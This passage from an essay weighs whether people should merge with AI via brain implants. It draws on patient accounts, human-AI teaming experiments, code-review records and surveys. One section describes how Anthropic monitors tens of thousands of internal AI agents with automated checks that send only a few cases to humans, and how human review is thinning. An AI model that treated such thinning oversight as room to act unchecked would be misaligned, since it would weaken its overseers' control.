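Researchers have done more interviews with people who have ordinary DBS, most of whom give their implants little thought. None of the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder in *Becoming more oneself?* felt alienated by theirs. One compared it to an artificial hip, which its owner forgets is there. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 29 people with Parkinson's disease, three of whom had trouble accepting the device in their bodies. One of them felt better after making an artwork from her chest X-ray. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a patient cheerfully described himself as a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

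Some patients have had much worse experiences. Tubig and Gilbert mention people who called themselves robots because their thoughts and desires seemed to come from the device, and a man with Parkinson's disease who recovered his movement but became manic and megalomaniacal.

Unlike the people who felt like robots, a patient in a 1999 case did not notice that something was wrong, according to Gilbert in *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*. During stimulation, she suddenly began to cry and said she no longer wished to live. When someone asked whether she was in pain, she said, "No, I'm fed up with life, I've had enough." The stimulation had caused her despair, but she explained it as a judgment about her life.

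This case is more troubling for merging than the fake hand movements, because the patient was wrong about where her feelings came from. Bertoni's volunteers were wrong about who had carried out their wish, but the wish was theirs. An AI that could write to the brain might change what Ruth wanted, and she might then sincerely give her own reasons for wanting it.

### Arbaugh and Harrell

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, described his life before the implant to Vance: "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." His only worry about the operation was that it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. He wanted to play video games again, and hoped that experiments on him would help other people with disabilities.

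He also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg before he had the implant, so he is not a neutral witness on whether a person can become one with a machine. But there is no reason to doubt what he says about dependence, and it suggests that much of the implant's value lies in ordinary things like sending his own messages.

Casey Harrell describes life with his speech implant as "more full of dynamic action" with friends, family and colleagues, according to PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer*. He rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

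When Harrell uses the implant to say what he thinks of it, his opinion passes through the software he is judging. This does little harm as long as he can check each sentence, but it would matter more in a merger. If the software also helped him decide what he meant, he would have nothing independent to compare the sentence with.

### What a merged person could tell us

This evidence comes from very few people, and nearly all of the implant users were seriously ill or disabled. When someone who was afraid to leave the house says a device gave her a self, that is partly because she no longer had to fear her seizures. Healthy people would have less to gain, and might be less willing to welcome an implant or less upset to lose it.

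The devices were also far less capable than their users. Serino's participant could catch the machine's errors because he knew which way he wanted his hand to move. A person merged with a much stronger AI might not know the right decision until the AI had helped her reach it. If the sense of agency depends on comparing an intention with a result, an AI that shapes both can always make them match, as the teacher did for the jewel in Egan's story.

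A merged person would still be the best witness to whether she was happy, whether she felt estranged from herself, and how much she wanted to keep the AI. But if she said that she felt like herself, only cleverer, we couldn't tell whether she was an enhanced person or a passenger, because we would expect both to say that.

Researchers could learn more by adapting Bertoni's experiment. With her consent, they could sometimes cut off the signals from her brain to the AI without telling her when, let the AI carry on using its own predictions, and compare the decisions with those made when the signals were on. If the decisions were just as good and she still said they were hers, her brain was probably contributing little even when the signals were on.

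The test would be easiest for someone like Karl, who only accepts or rejects an AI's plans, because the AI could run without him. It would be much harder for someone with an exocortex, since cutting the connection might disrupt her thinking so badly that she noticed at once. She would also have to trust the people running the test. Bertoni's volunteers learned they hadn't been in control only because the researchers had kept a record and told them the truth.

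## Experiments and workplace records on people using AI

Researchers can't yet compare a merged person's results with those of her AI working alone, but they have often made that comparison for people who use AI through a screen. They have also studied whether the person or the AI is in control, by giving people an AI that is sometimes wrong or favors one opinion and counting how many go along with it.

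### Do people improve an AI's work?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks varied so much, the paper reports differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with an AI than without one, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above nearly three quarters of those working alone. But the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

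The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the pair outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One study in the review found both patterns with the same set-up, in which people saw the AI's answer, sometimes with a note on how accurate it was, and then made the final decision.

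| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |

In the bird task, the AI alone got 27 out of 100 pictures wrong, while a person and the AI together got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected many of its mistakes. In the hotel task, errors rose from 27 to 31 out of 100 when people worked with the AI, so they rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

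This counts against merging with a superintelligence, because the merged person would usually be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Being human would not be enough for her to help, but she still could if she knew about a particular weakness of the AI.

The older experiments may understate how well pairs of people and AI can perform. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Pairs did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing from a list. They seemed to gain 0.19 standard deviations on creative tasks, but that estimate is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

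Most of those experiments used AI systems much simpler than today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did much better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap looks larger than in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

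Pairs did better in the newer studies when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since those studies may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for and read the papers for the review, and its human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check. The review included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time the results appeared. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction, and stronger models should make it harder for people to add anything.

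Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has measured how often its models choose a better next step in research sessions than the human researcher. Its best model at the time did so in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to gentic.news. The researchers' choice was still at least as good about a third of the time. Researchers could make a valuable contribution if they could identify those cases, but overruling the model at random would make the work worse.

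### What happened to chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing together. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers improved both players' moves, but Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay "The Chess Master and the Computer" that they had also canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

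In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that was open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. They were good at getting their programs to examine the right positions more deeply, and they knew when to trust each program. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players who used computers well could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used computers less well.

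Like the people identifying birds, the amateurs helped by knowing when the machine was likely to be wrong. This knowledge lost its value as programs improved. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. That suggests people still helped, although the totals also depend on how many of each took part. In 2017 AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, without losing a game.

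It is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping, because nobody ran a long series of matches between a program alone and the same program with a human partner. People clearly helped in 2005 and probably still did in 2014, but any help they give now is too small to see in the results. In top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Human players evidently find few ideas that their opponent's computer can't answer, although good chess may simply lead to a draw, in which case a human's help wouldn't show.

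If Arbaugh had a link to a current chess program, the program would almost certainly play as well without him. But people stayed useful in chess for well over a decade after a machine first beat the world champion, because the machines still had weaknesses that a person could learn. The same could happen in other fields, perhaps for longer in those where, unlike in chess, people disagree about what counts as a good result and a human may be needed to decide.

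### Adopting an AI's opinions

Whether people steer the work they do with AI is a separate question from whether they help with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set it up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

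People who wrote with an AI assistant that favored one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. Their survey answers also shifted toward that side, so they hadn't just accepted the assistant's sentences to finish sooner.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, "Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues" (2024), tested 2,582 people in two experiments on topics such as the death penalty. Their attitudes also moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

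The assistant's words appear in the middle of the writer's own sentence, and once she accepts them they are part of what she has said. People also change their minds after reading a newspaper column, and there is nothing wrong with learning from an argument, but the column has someone else's name on it. Co-writing is therefore the closest thing in ordinary life to an implant that puts suggestions among a person's thoughts.

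### Cognitive surrender

An opinion about social media can't easily be right or wrong, so these studies can't show whether people accept answers they should have rejected. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked when it covered half the lake, many people say 24 days, but the answer is 47.

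Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. This is a large effect by the usual standards (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had given them wrong answers.

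Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or reasoning. Writing from a software engineer's point of view in *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) says that someone who delegates a task still takes responsibility for the answer, while someone who surrenders no longer feels there is anything to check.

Surrender can still be beneficial, though. If people gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, they benefit on average as long as it is right more than three times in eight. Real chatbots do far better than that on most simple questions, so it is reasonable to rely on them, and people have less reason to check as chatbots become more reliable. A person who accepts everything from an AI that is right 99% of the time will be right far more often than she would be alone, without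 contributing anything to the answers.

People rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when the researchers paid them for being right and gave them immediate feedback, although a faulty chatbot still hurt their results. People deferred to the chatbot less if they trusted AI less, enjoyed thinking hard, or scored higher on reasoning tests. Time pressure made people do worse, but an accurate chatbot made up for some of the loss.

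Immediate feedback would be hard to provide in a merger with a superintelligence, because someone has to know the right answer to give it. If an AI persuaded Ruth to take a job in another city, she would never find out how her life would have gone if she had refused. Feedback on small, checkable matters might even make her trust the AI more on large ones.

### A company that doubled its output

Workplace records cover years of real decisions, whereas laboratory puzzles take a few minutes and put no one's job at risk. Software companies keep the most detailed records. A developer usually submits a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it is added. This review is a kind of veto, so the records show how people use one as an AI does more of the work.

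In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. After allowing for other changes at the company, the paper estimates that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

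The company's total volume roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it merged about 11 without human review. It now handles about 310 in the same time and, by these percentages, merges nearly 100 of them without human review, about nine times as many as before.

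He and colleagues found no sign in their rough measures of quality that the company had become careless. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, and changes written by AI were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. But if quality did hold up, the reviews that people stopped doing had been adding little, so by the removal test the human part of the checking was smaller than it looked.

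People still had a large role in deciding what to build, which these records don't measure. The records show how a veto can weaken even when no one takes it away. The merged shipping manager who approves plans she hasn't read would be acting much like these reviewers when they are busy.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests there get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviews that do happen. When people take part, they often tell the agent what to do next instead of judging the result. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that when a person and an AI make a pull request together, developers usually close it without an explicit review, perhaps because many of these changes are easy.

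How often people review AI-written work also depends on who uses the AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes, but the gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight. For contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they were never the most closely supervised developers.

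*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers may be more thorough with AI-written code when they do review it.

### When Claude leads the research

AI companies are a more revealing case because their staff use the strongest models and know them well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI leads a task when it can do most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under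 close human direction. It is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the company based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. There is no standard method yet for comparing such figures across companies. The direction of change is believable, but the exact share is less certain.

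People still choose the tasks that Claude "leads". A researcher can set the direction for days of work with one sentence, such as a request for a faster way to train a model, but she can't watch all of that work. About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment. Software checks each action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Only about 50 of those reach a person. People therefore supervise by setting the rules and handling a few serious cases, and they depend on other software to find those cases.

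Human review can also slow work down. By mid-2026, it had become the slowest step in writing code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law predicts this bottleneck, which puts pressure on the company to review less.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mainly use the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October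 2026* (2026) states that outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence, partly because people find these questions hard to answer accurately. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it is less clear that people have become better at judging how much of the work is theirs.

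### What a closer link might change

The main weakness of these pairs is that a person often can't tell which of a stronger AI's answers to reject. A faster connection wouldn't solve this by itself. In the 2024 review, telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given an answer, made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but the studies with explanations also differed from the others in other ways.

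An implant would have to improve a person's understanding, not just deliver the explanation faster. For example, it might let a woman understand an AI's proof as well as a mathematician who has worked on it for weeks. The most plausible way to achieve that is an exocortex that has learned alongside her brain for years. She might then be able to catch the AI's mistakes, as people did with the bird photographs. Current evidence doesn't rule this out, but nobody has shown that a device can give people this kind of understanding.

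The link might instead remove the pause in which people check an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has a chance to doubt the answer while reading it, though many of Shaw and Nave's participants didn't use that chance. An answer that simply came to mind would allow no such pause unless the designers built one in, as they did for Harrell. The co-writing experiments suggest this danger is real, since most people failed to notice a slant even in suggestions that were visible on a screen.

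Other findings may not apply to merged people, because volunteers in the laboratory use an unfamiliar AI briefly and have little to lose, whereas a merged person would live with hers for years. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' code output kept rising with experience and had doubled after about nine months of using AI, but there is no sign that anyone became better at judging the code. Long familiarity could just as easily lead a person to stop checking the AI's work.

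If dividing up the work is what helps pairs, then Ines, whose feelings and planning come from different sources, has a better arrangement than someone whose brain and exocortex work on the same thought together. Sharing a thought process makes the second case a merger in the strict sense, but it also makes it harder to give each partner only the work it does best.

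## Merging compared with being served and with enhancing oneself

People might want to merge for their own benefit, even if it didn't improve the AI's work. But a superintelligence that served a person could give them its results, and a person who enhanced themselves enough could produce such results without it. Unless merging offers something that neither of these does, it is only an indirect way of getting one or the other.

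### What only a merger could give

AI might help with wishes that people can't put into words. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an online essay written around the start of 2024, imagines someone with an essay half formed in her mind. An AI with access to her brain would pick up the connections between her ideas, including some she hadn't noticed, and another AI would research and write the essay in a few seconds. This would be an extraordinary service, but not a merger, because she would find out what she thought by reading the finished essay.

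The founders of Merge Labs hope for a wider experience of life. Blania told Core Memory that a brain device "widens our own experience of the world and the universe." An AI servant can't do this for anyone. It can describe the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers, but a woman who wants to see them has to change herself. She would need an interface and a brain that learned to use it, but she wouldn't need a second mind. Blania's hope is therefore a good reason to build interfaces but a much weaker reason to merge with an AI.

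Merging might also be quicker than self-enhancement. Becoming a much better planner could take years, even if someone knew how to do it, whereas Ines could buy a planning module and use it at once. This is probably the most practical reason to borrow an ability instead of developing one.

Thinking a thought together with someone else is the only benefit of merging that neither alternative could supply, because a person can't do it alone and a servant can't do it for them. Sotala and Valpola wanted exocortices mainly to join people to one another in this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) suggests that people might go much further and fuse with each other until few separate persons remained. Its examples come mostly from fiction, such as Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers swap bodies and finally become one being, so they are little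 evidence of how likely this is. If the partner were an AI, the appeal would also depend on whether the AI could experience the thought too.

### The three options side by side

In other respects, merging mostly falls between the two alternatives or combines their drawbacks.

| | Being served | Merging | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whatever the AI can explain to an ordinary mind | Depends on how much of the AI's thinking she follows | Her own |
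| Authorship | She asked for the result | Shared, in proportions that are hard to measure | Hers |
| Authority over outcomes | Possible, but hard to use well | Possible, but the AI may shape her wishes | Possible, and easier to use well |
| Reversibility | She can stop asking | Hard once her brain has adapted | Easy for a drug, impossible if an upload destroys her brain |
| Dependence on a provider | High, but she can switch | High, and switching is hard | Low in her own brain, high for an upload on rented computers |

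Mathematicians have already received a result from a computer without gaining much understanding. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Their computer went through nearly 2,000 cases, far too many to check by hand. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof didn't show them why it was true.

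Authorship depends partly on what other people will give someone credit for. A duke who commissions a cathedral deserves some credit for its existence but none for its design. People who enhance themselves have a stronger claim to what they make, though others might not accept it. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged users of cognitive augmentation less favorably for authenticity and achievement than users of devices for movement or the senses. That seems a little unfair, since people don't generally think less of intellectual work done with the help of coffee.

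None of the three options gives anyone authority by itself, since authority doesn't depend on ability. Self-enhancement only makes it easier for a person to tell whether others are carrying out her decisions.

Merging's biggest disadvantage in this comparison is dependence on the provider. Someone who uses an AI as a servant can ask a rival company's AI for a second opinion, or switch to it. A merged person would have to wait while a new system learned to work with her brain, and Rita Leggett's experience shows what can happen when a manufacturer fails. Public confidence in the likely providers is also limited. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens and found that 47% trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, while 46% trusted them not much or not at all.

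### An unstable middle

Much of what merging would offer depends on how much of the AI's thinking the person follows. This leads to an argument that merging is not a separate option from being served by an AI or enhancing oneself. If the AI in a merged mind reaches a conclusion and the person receives it without following the reasoning, an AI is serving her from inside her head. If she follows the reasoning, she can now think thoughts that used to be beyond her, so she has enhanced herself.

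A mixture might also be hard to maintain. Someone who follows half of an AI's reasoning today will follow less of it next year if the AI improves and she doesn't. She could keep up by continually enhancing herself. Otherwise she will gradually become someone the AI serves. Competition makes the second outcome more likely, because following the AI's reasoning takes people time.

### A mathematician who "has" a proof

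Nadia is a mathematician with an implant that connects her to an AI far better at mathematics than she is. She has spent years on a conjecture about prime numbers. One night the AI proves it, and in the morning she "has" the proof.

This might only mean that she wakes up certain that the conjecture is true. She would then know no more than if the AI had emailed her the word "true". She might even be worse off, since with the email she would at least know that the answer came from the AI.

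The implant might instead let her recall every line and confirm that each one follows from those before it, so she would no longer have to rely on the AI's assurance that the proof is correct. But proof-checking software can do this too, and a person can know every line of a proof and still miss the idea. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Students who memorize this proof often conclude that the result is always prime, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

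Finally, Nadia might see why the proof works. She could explain it to a colleague, say which step would fail without a certain assumption, and adapt the idea to another problem. If she can do all this with the link switched off, the AI has taught her something. If her old brain could never have learned it, the AI has enhanced her.

The argument holds up well so far, but the case is harder if Nadia can do all of this only with the link on. A schoolchild who needs pencil and paper to multiply two long numbers still understands what she is doing, because she knows the reason for each step. If Nadia uses the AI in this way, to hold more material than her brain can, then she understands the proof while she is connected. But if the AI also supplies the reason each time she looks for one, it is serving her one step at a time.

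Understanding can be partial too. Mathematicians often know the overall plan of a proof and trust their colleagues on some of the technical steps. Nadia could do the same, which would give her more than the conclusion but less than all the reasoning. But she could also do this with a human co-author or a chatbot, without brain surgery.

### Thoughts that arrive by themselves

Defenders of merging can reply that we also reach conclusions in ordinary thought through processes we don't see. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described working on a class of functions before a trip, then putting them out of his mind. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define them were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result after he got home. Nobody would say that Poincaré's unconscious mind merely served him, so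 it seems arbitrary to say this of Nadia's AI just because it works out of sight.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Nadia must follow every step, since hardly anyone would be the author of their own ideas by that standard. But the two cases differ in other ways. Poincaré's idea followed long conscious work on the problem, it came from a brain shaped by his own mathematical training and interests, and he could check it. Ideas from an exocortex that had learned alongside Nadia for twenty years could have these features. Proofs from an AI that proves theorems for a million customers would have few of them, and might be too long for her to check.

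But the reply supports merging less than it seems to. The more an exocortex resembles Poincaré's unconscious mind, the more natural it is to say that Nadia has become a better mathematician. She then keeps her authorship, but she does so by enhancing herself with a device. Merging in this sense might be a way to enhance oneself, and perhaps the only practical way for someone who wants to keep her brain.

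### Danaher's cyborg utopia and Russell's objection

The philosopher John Danaher discusses a similar choice in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He is happy for machines to take over most paid work, but he worries that if they also make the discoveries and solve society's problems, people will enjoy the benefits without having done anything to bring them about.

One solution he considers is a "cyborg utopia", in which people join with technology closely enough to remain the ones who act. It would preserve the place many of us already value as creatures who survive by using their intelligence. It would also open up new abilities, experiences and projects, so people would always have more to pursue.

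Danaher has several doubts about merging with machines. People who could keep up with machines might have to go on competing for jobs, which he would like them to escape. They would depend on their devices and on whoever controlled those devices. Some of our values may make sense only for separate individuals with human limits. And the technology might not work soon enough to help. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave practical problems to machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits they value for their own sake.

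His case for cyborgs is mostly a case for self-enhancement, because an implant that just gave people conclusions would leave them as cut off from the results as before. In his virtual utopia, people accept being served and look for achievement elsewhere. This is less bleak than it sounds, since millions of people enjoy chess even though a program on their phone could beat the world champion.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to people having to merge with AI, but not to implants they happen to want. He suggests that if people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

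Musk could answer that if people have already made the mistake, surgery may be the best choice left. But that is true only if merging would protect people, and there is little reason to think it would protect them from an unaligned AI.

Russell thinks being served carries dangers too. Each generation has had to teach the next what it knows, or the knowledge would be lost. If machines can run everything, people may stop learning. A woman can stop using an AI servant in its first year without much trouble, but her great-grandchildren might find that nobody remembers how to do the work. Being served may therefore be much harder for a society to reverse than for a person.

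### Whether merging would end humanity

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay in The Nation, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) makes a more radical objection. Torres separates technologies that improve the human condition from those that would replace it, and puts the merge in the second group. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age, and could exchange memories so freely that individuals dissolved into a hive mind. Torres considers them a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the same objection, arguing that merging, which Altman presents as humanity's only way to avoid extinction, would itself make humanity extinct.

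The charge is mainly about uploading and is much weaker against brain implants. Arbaugh is as human as he was before he got his implant. Torres also grants that people have been merging with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools, though Torres sees students leaving their thinking to chatbots as a small step toward Altman's goal.

The best answer starts from how much people have already changed. Hyperdimensional points out that writing is an invention, and that complicated reasoning must have been very hard before people could reread their earlier thoughts. Writing changed the human mind profoundly, yet few people think it destroyed humanity. Perhaps humanity matters because of things like love, curiosity and people's concern for each other, rather than its present form. If people freely chose a change that preserved these, it would be odd to call the result extinction, even if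 a biologist classified them as a new species.

Much depends on whether people would choose the change and whether it would preserve what matters. If Schneider's worry about chips is right, universal uploading could end all human consciousness, even though the uploads still talked about love. Adopting writing carried no such risk. Hyperdimensional's essay calls merging an "intensely personal matter" and expresses hope that people will be able to opt out, but says this may not be possible.

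The charge is therefore serious if everyone has to upload, but unconvincing if a few people choose to. Torres expects the rich to reserve uploading for themselves, but then most of humanity would not have merged. Everyone else would have good reason to fear a small group with enormous power, but that is a different objection, and it would apply just as much if the group had stayed human and owned the AI.

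### What people say they want

In the fall of 2021, before Neuralink's first human implant, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about brain chips that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information" (*Computer chips in human brains*). 20% said they would want one and 78% said they would not (*AI and Human Enhancement*, 2022). More people thought widespread use would be bad for society than good, by 56% to 13%.

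Their answers depended on what the chip was for. While 77% favored implants that would help paralyzed people move, only 25% favored using them to search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed it. That use is close to the link Altman would like for himself. If the chips were widely used, 24% expected people's decisions to improve and 31% expected them to get worse. A similar survey in 2016 found that two-thirds of Americans didn't want a chip. UPI (2016) quotes a participant in a focus group that year who thought it unnatural to be "going beyond healthy".

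*Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey in 17 countries and other markets, in which 20% of respondents (25% of men and 15% of women) said they would consider a brain chip. Americans were more critical of enhancement in general. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" in 2023, and 59% opposed uploading minds to computers.

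More recent work covers a wider range of technologies. In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK which kinds of BCI they would consider using. YouGov (2025) asked whether a world with a single connected mind would be better or worse than the present one. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) covers robotic and virtual bodies that people would control. Wehrle and colleagues described imaginary wearable BCIs to German volunteers.

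| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Osta and colleagues | 806 UK adults, December 2023 to March 2024 | A BCI "to enhance my cognitive abilities" | 13% would consider an implant, 48% a device without surgery, 45% neither (some gave more than one answer) |
| YouGov | 7,352 British adults, December 2025 | One connected mind, with no crime or conflict but no free will | Apparently 11% better, 60% worse, 29% don't know |
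| Cybernetic avatars | 1,001 people in Dubai, published January 2026 | Avatars that extend people's abilities | 77.5% agreed with using them to communicate in many languages, 68.7% to learn |
| Wehrle and colleagues | 1,142 people in Germany, published November 2026 | "If I had access to this technology, I would use it", and two similar statements | Average of 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 7 |

The German average looks fairly favorable, but it includes devices that restore lost abilities. Wehrle and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a BCI to restore a lost ability than to maintain or improve a normal one, and less willing to use one for concentration than for sight or hand control. These differences closely followed how fair and morally right people thought each use was. That doesn't prove the moral judgment came first, since someone who dislikes a device may call it unfair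 for that reason.

The UK figures probably overstate support. El-Osta and colleagues recruited most of their participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and two-thirds of them were atheists. Pew Research Center found that very religious Americans were much more opposed to brain chips than other Americans. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) also gave two American samples the same survey and found that 57% of the Prolific users supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of a more representative group.

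YouGov's question combines two very different things, so someone who would love to share thoughts with her husband could still answer "worse" because she wanted to keep her free will. The Dubai study and the UK answers both suggest that people may like the abilities much more than the surgery. But none of these surveys asked whether people would rather merge, have a superintelligence serve them or enhance themselves.

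### A choice nobody has faced

In the 2021 survey, 59% of Americans said that widespread use of brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported this as six in ten who "would consider" having one. That overstates the result, because someone can find the idea more acceptable and still oppose it. Only 20% in the same survey said they wanted a chip.

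Most people also know little about the technology they are being asked about, and 65% of the UK participants had never heard of BCIs before the survey. They answered without a price to consider, a surgeon to question or a colleague who already had a device. Their answers are good evidence of what worries people now, and governments should consider them when writing rules for these devices, but they don't reliably predict what the same people would do if offered one. Many people objected to in vitro fertilization before the first baby was born from it in 1978, and later came to accept it. The opposite can also happen, as when people pay for a gym membership and then don't use it.

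People seem to know they might not act on their present wishes. In 2021, 60% of Americans expected most people to feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread. If most of the 78% who didn't want one had one twenty years later, sales figures wouldn't show whether they had changed their minds or given in to pressure.
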